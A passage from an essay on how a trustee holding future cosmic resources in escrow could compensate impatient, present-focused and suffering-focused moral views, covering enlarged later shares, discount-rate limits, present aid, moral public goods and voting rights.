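to be worth as much as the original share today. At 1% a year, the factor is 2.7 after 100 years and about 21,000 after 1,000 years. At 0.1%, it is only 1.1 after 100 years and 2.7 after 1,000.

This method is limited because no view can receive more than all of the resources. A view with a 20% claim can increase its share at most fivefold, which at a 1% discount rate makes up for a wait of about 161 years. The table shows the same limit for other claims and discount rates.

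| Size of the claim | Longest wait at 0.1% a year | Longest wait at 0.5% a year | Longest wait at 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,600 years | 920 years | 460 years |
| 5% | 3,000 years | 600 years | 300 years |
| 20% | 1,610 years | 323 years | 161 years |
| 50% | 690 years | 139 years | 70 years |

At these limits, the compensated view gets everything and the others get nothing, which they would never accept. If the others gave up a tenth of their resources, a 20% claim would grow to 28%. At a 1% discount rate, that increase would make up for a wait of only about 34 years.

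Small views seem to do better in the table, but only if few others need compensation. If ten views each have a 5% claim and discount at 1%, their claims total 50%, and the trustee can't fully compensate them all for a wait of more than 70 years.

If reflection makes the resources more useful, there is more to share out. If it doubled the value of every unit to everyone, the holders of the other 80% could give up half of their resources and still be as well off as under immediate division. The view with a 20% claim would then have 60%, and at a 1% discount rate it could break even after a wait of about 180 years. After a thousand-year escrow, even this larger share would be worth almost nothing at that discount rate.

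The ceiling matters less for views whose weight on later well-being levels off. If the weight never falls below a tenth, ten times the original share is always enough, so a trustee could in principle compensate the holder of a 5% claim for a wait of any length.

Enlarging a later share cannot compensate people who have died. If a trustee gives a present-people view ten times its share when only a tenth of the people it covers are still alive, the total may look right on a linear version of the view. But all of it goes to the survivors, so the trustee is compensating them for other people's deaths.

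Larger shares also give people a stronger reason to lie than early payments do. If A's supporters get 2.7 units in year 100 for each unit they would otherwise receive today, B's supporters will say they discount at 1% too. Offering everyone a choice doesn't separate the groups, because B values the larger late payment even more than A does. The trustee would have to judge people's sincerity, because a fixed total makes it impossible to pay everybody extra.

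Combining larger shares with free sale doesn't solve the problem either. A could sell its enlarged claims to B, but B has limited first-century resources to pay with. If B was already offering all of them, enlarging A's claims would only lower the price of each late unit. A's present holders would get nothing more, and B would end up with the extra galaxies.

### Paying in something other than galaxies

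Present aid is the most direct compensation for views concerned with people now alive, and the trustee could fund it by selling some later claims. Suppose patient buyers paid $5 trillion, or 1% of the world's assets, for claims to a tenth of all reachable resources. That would provide about $6,250 for each of the poorest 800 million people. A sale by the trustee could also be fairer than millions of private sales, because the trustee can hold an open auction, while people who need medicine next month have to take what buyers offer.

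The resources for sale would have to come out of somebody's claim. If the trustee took a tenth of every claim, everyone would contribute at the same rate, but people with patient views would bear almost all of the loss as judged by each view's own standards, because people who will die before the release could never have used what they gave up. Those with patient views could recover their loss if reflection made the remaining nine-tenths about 11% more valuable.

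Some patient people may be glad to contribute anyway. Forethought uses the term "moral public goods" for things that many people want to exist for moral reasons, possibly including poverty relief and animal welfare. It imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each values a galaxy spent on simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as one spent on a good that everyone shares, such as happy civilisations. Acting alone, each would spend everything on simulations. If they all switch, each gets a million galaxies' worth of the shared good, which is a thousand times better by their own standards. Similarly, patient people who each care a little about present suffering might all prefer a general levy for relief, even though none would pay for much of it alone.

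Each contributor to a shared good would like it even better if the others paid. Forethought at first hoped that advanced AI would let people solve this free-rider problem through voluntary contracts, but came to think it surprisingly hard. People might even alter their own minds so that they no longer cared about the shared good and could refuse to contribute. Governments have usually dealt with free riders through taxation, and a trustee could similarly take the contribution before distributing any claims. The argument also depends on people's preferences. If they always devote a fixed fraction of their wealth to moral causes, making relief cheaper for each contributor won't lead them to spend more on it.

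Medical research may be worth more to people alive now than direct payments. A treatment that let them live until the resources are released would allow them to use claims that would otherwise be worthless to them, and it would also benefit people who are willing to wait. It wouldn't help those who die before it is ready, so it can't replace care for people who are already very ill.

For supporters of suffering-focused views, the best compensation might be a say in what happens during the wait. They could ask for better treatment of farmed animals, or for limits on experiments with digital minds that might suffer. Supporters of patient views could grant these requests without giving up any galaxies. Unlike most views that lose by waiting, suffering-focused views might also gain a great deal from a larger later share, because their supporters could leave more galaxies empty.

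Impatient groups could also get extra votes on any proposal to extend the escrow, since by their own standards they lose far more from another century of delay than patient groups do. Limiting the extra votes to extensions would prevent impatient groups from using them to open the escrow at once. But if the first release comes after everyone now alive has died, the votes would do nothing for people who care only about the present generation.

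It seems fair to ask those who gain from waiting to pay for it. The people who gain most will use the galaxies in year 1,000, after reflection has improved their choices, and they can't send anything back to someone who needs medical treatment now. People alive today would have to pay on their behalf, either by buying later claims or by accepting a levy on their wealth. Those with a patient view have good reason to do this, because they value improvements in year 1,000 as much as improvements today. The money has to arrive while the people it compensates are still alive, so the trustee would need to collect most of it before the escrow begins or soon afterwards.
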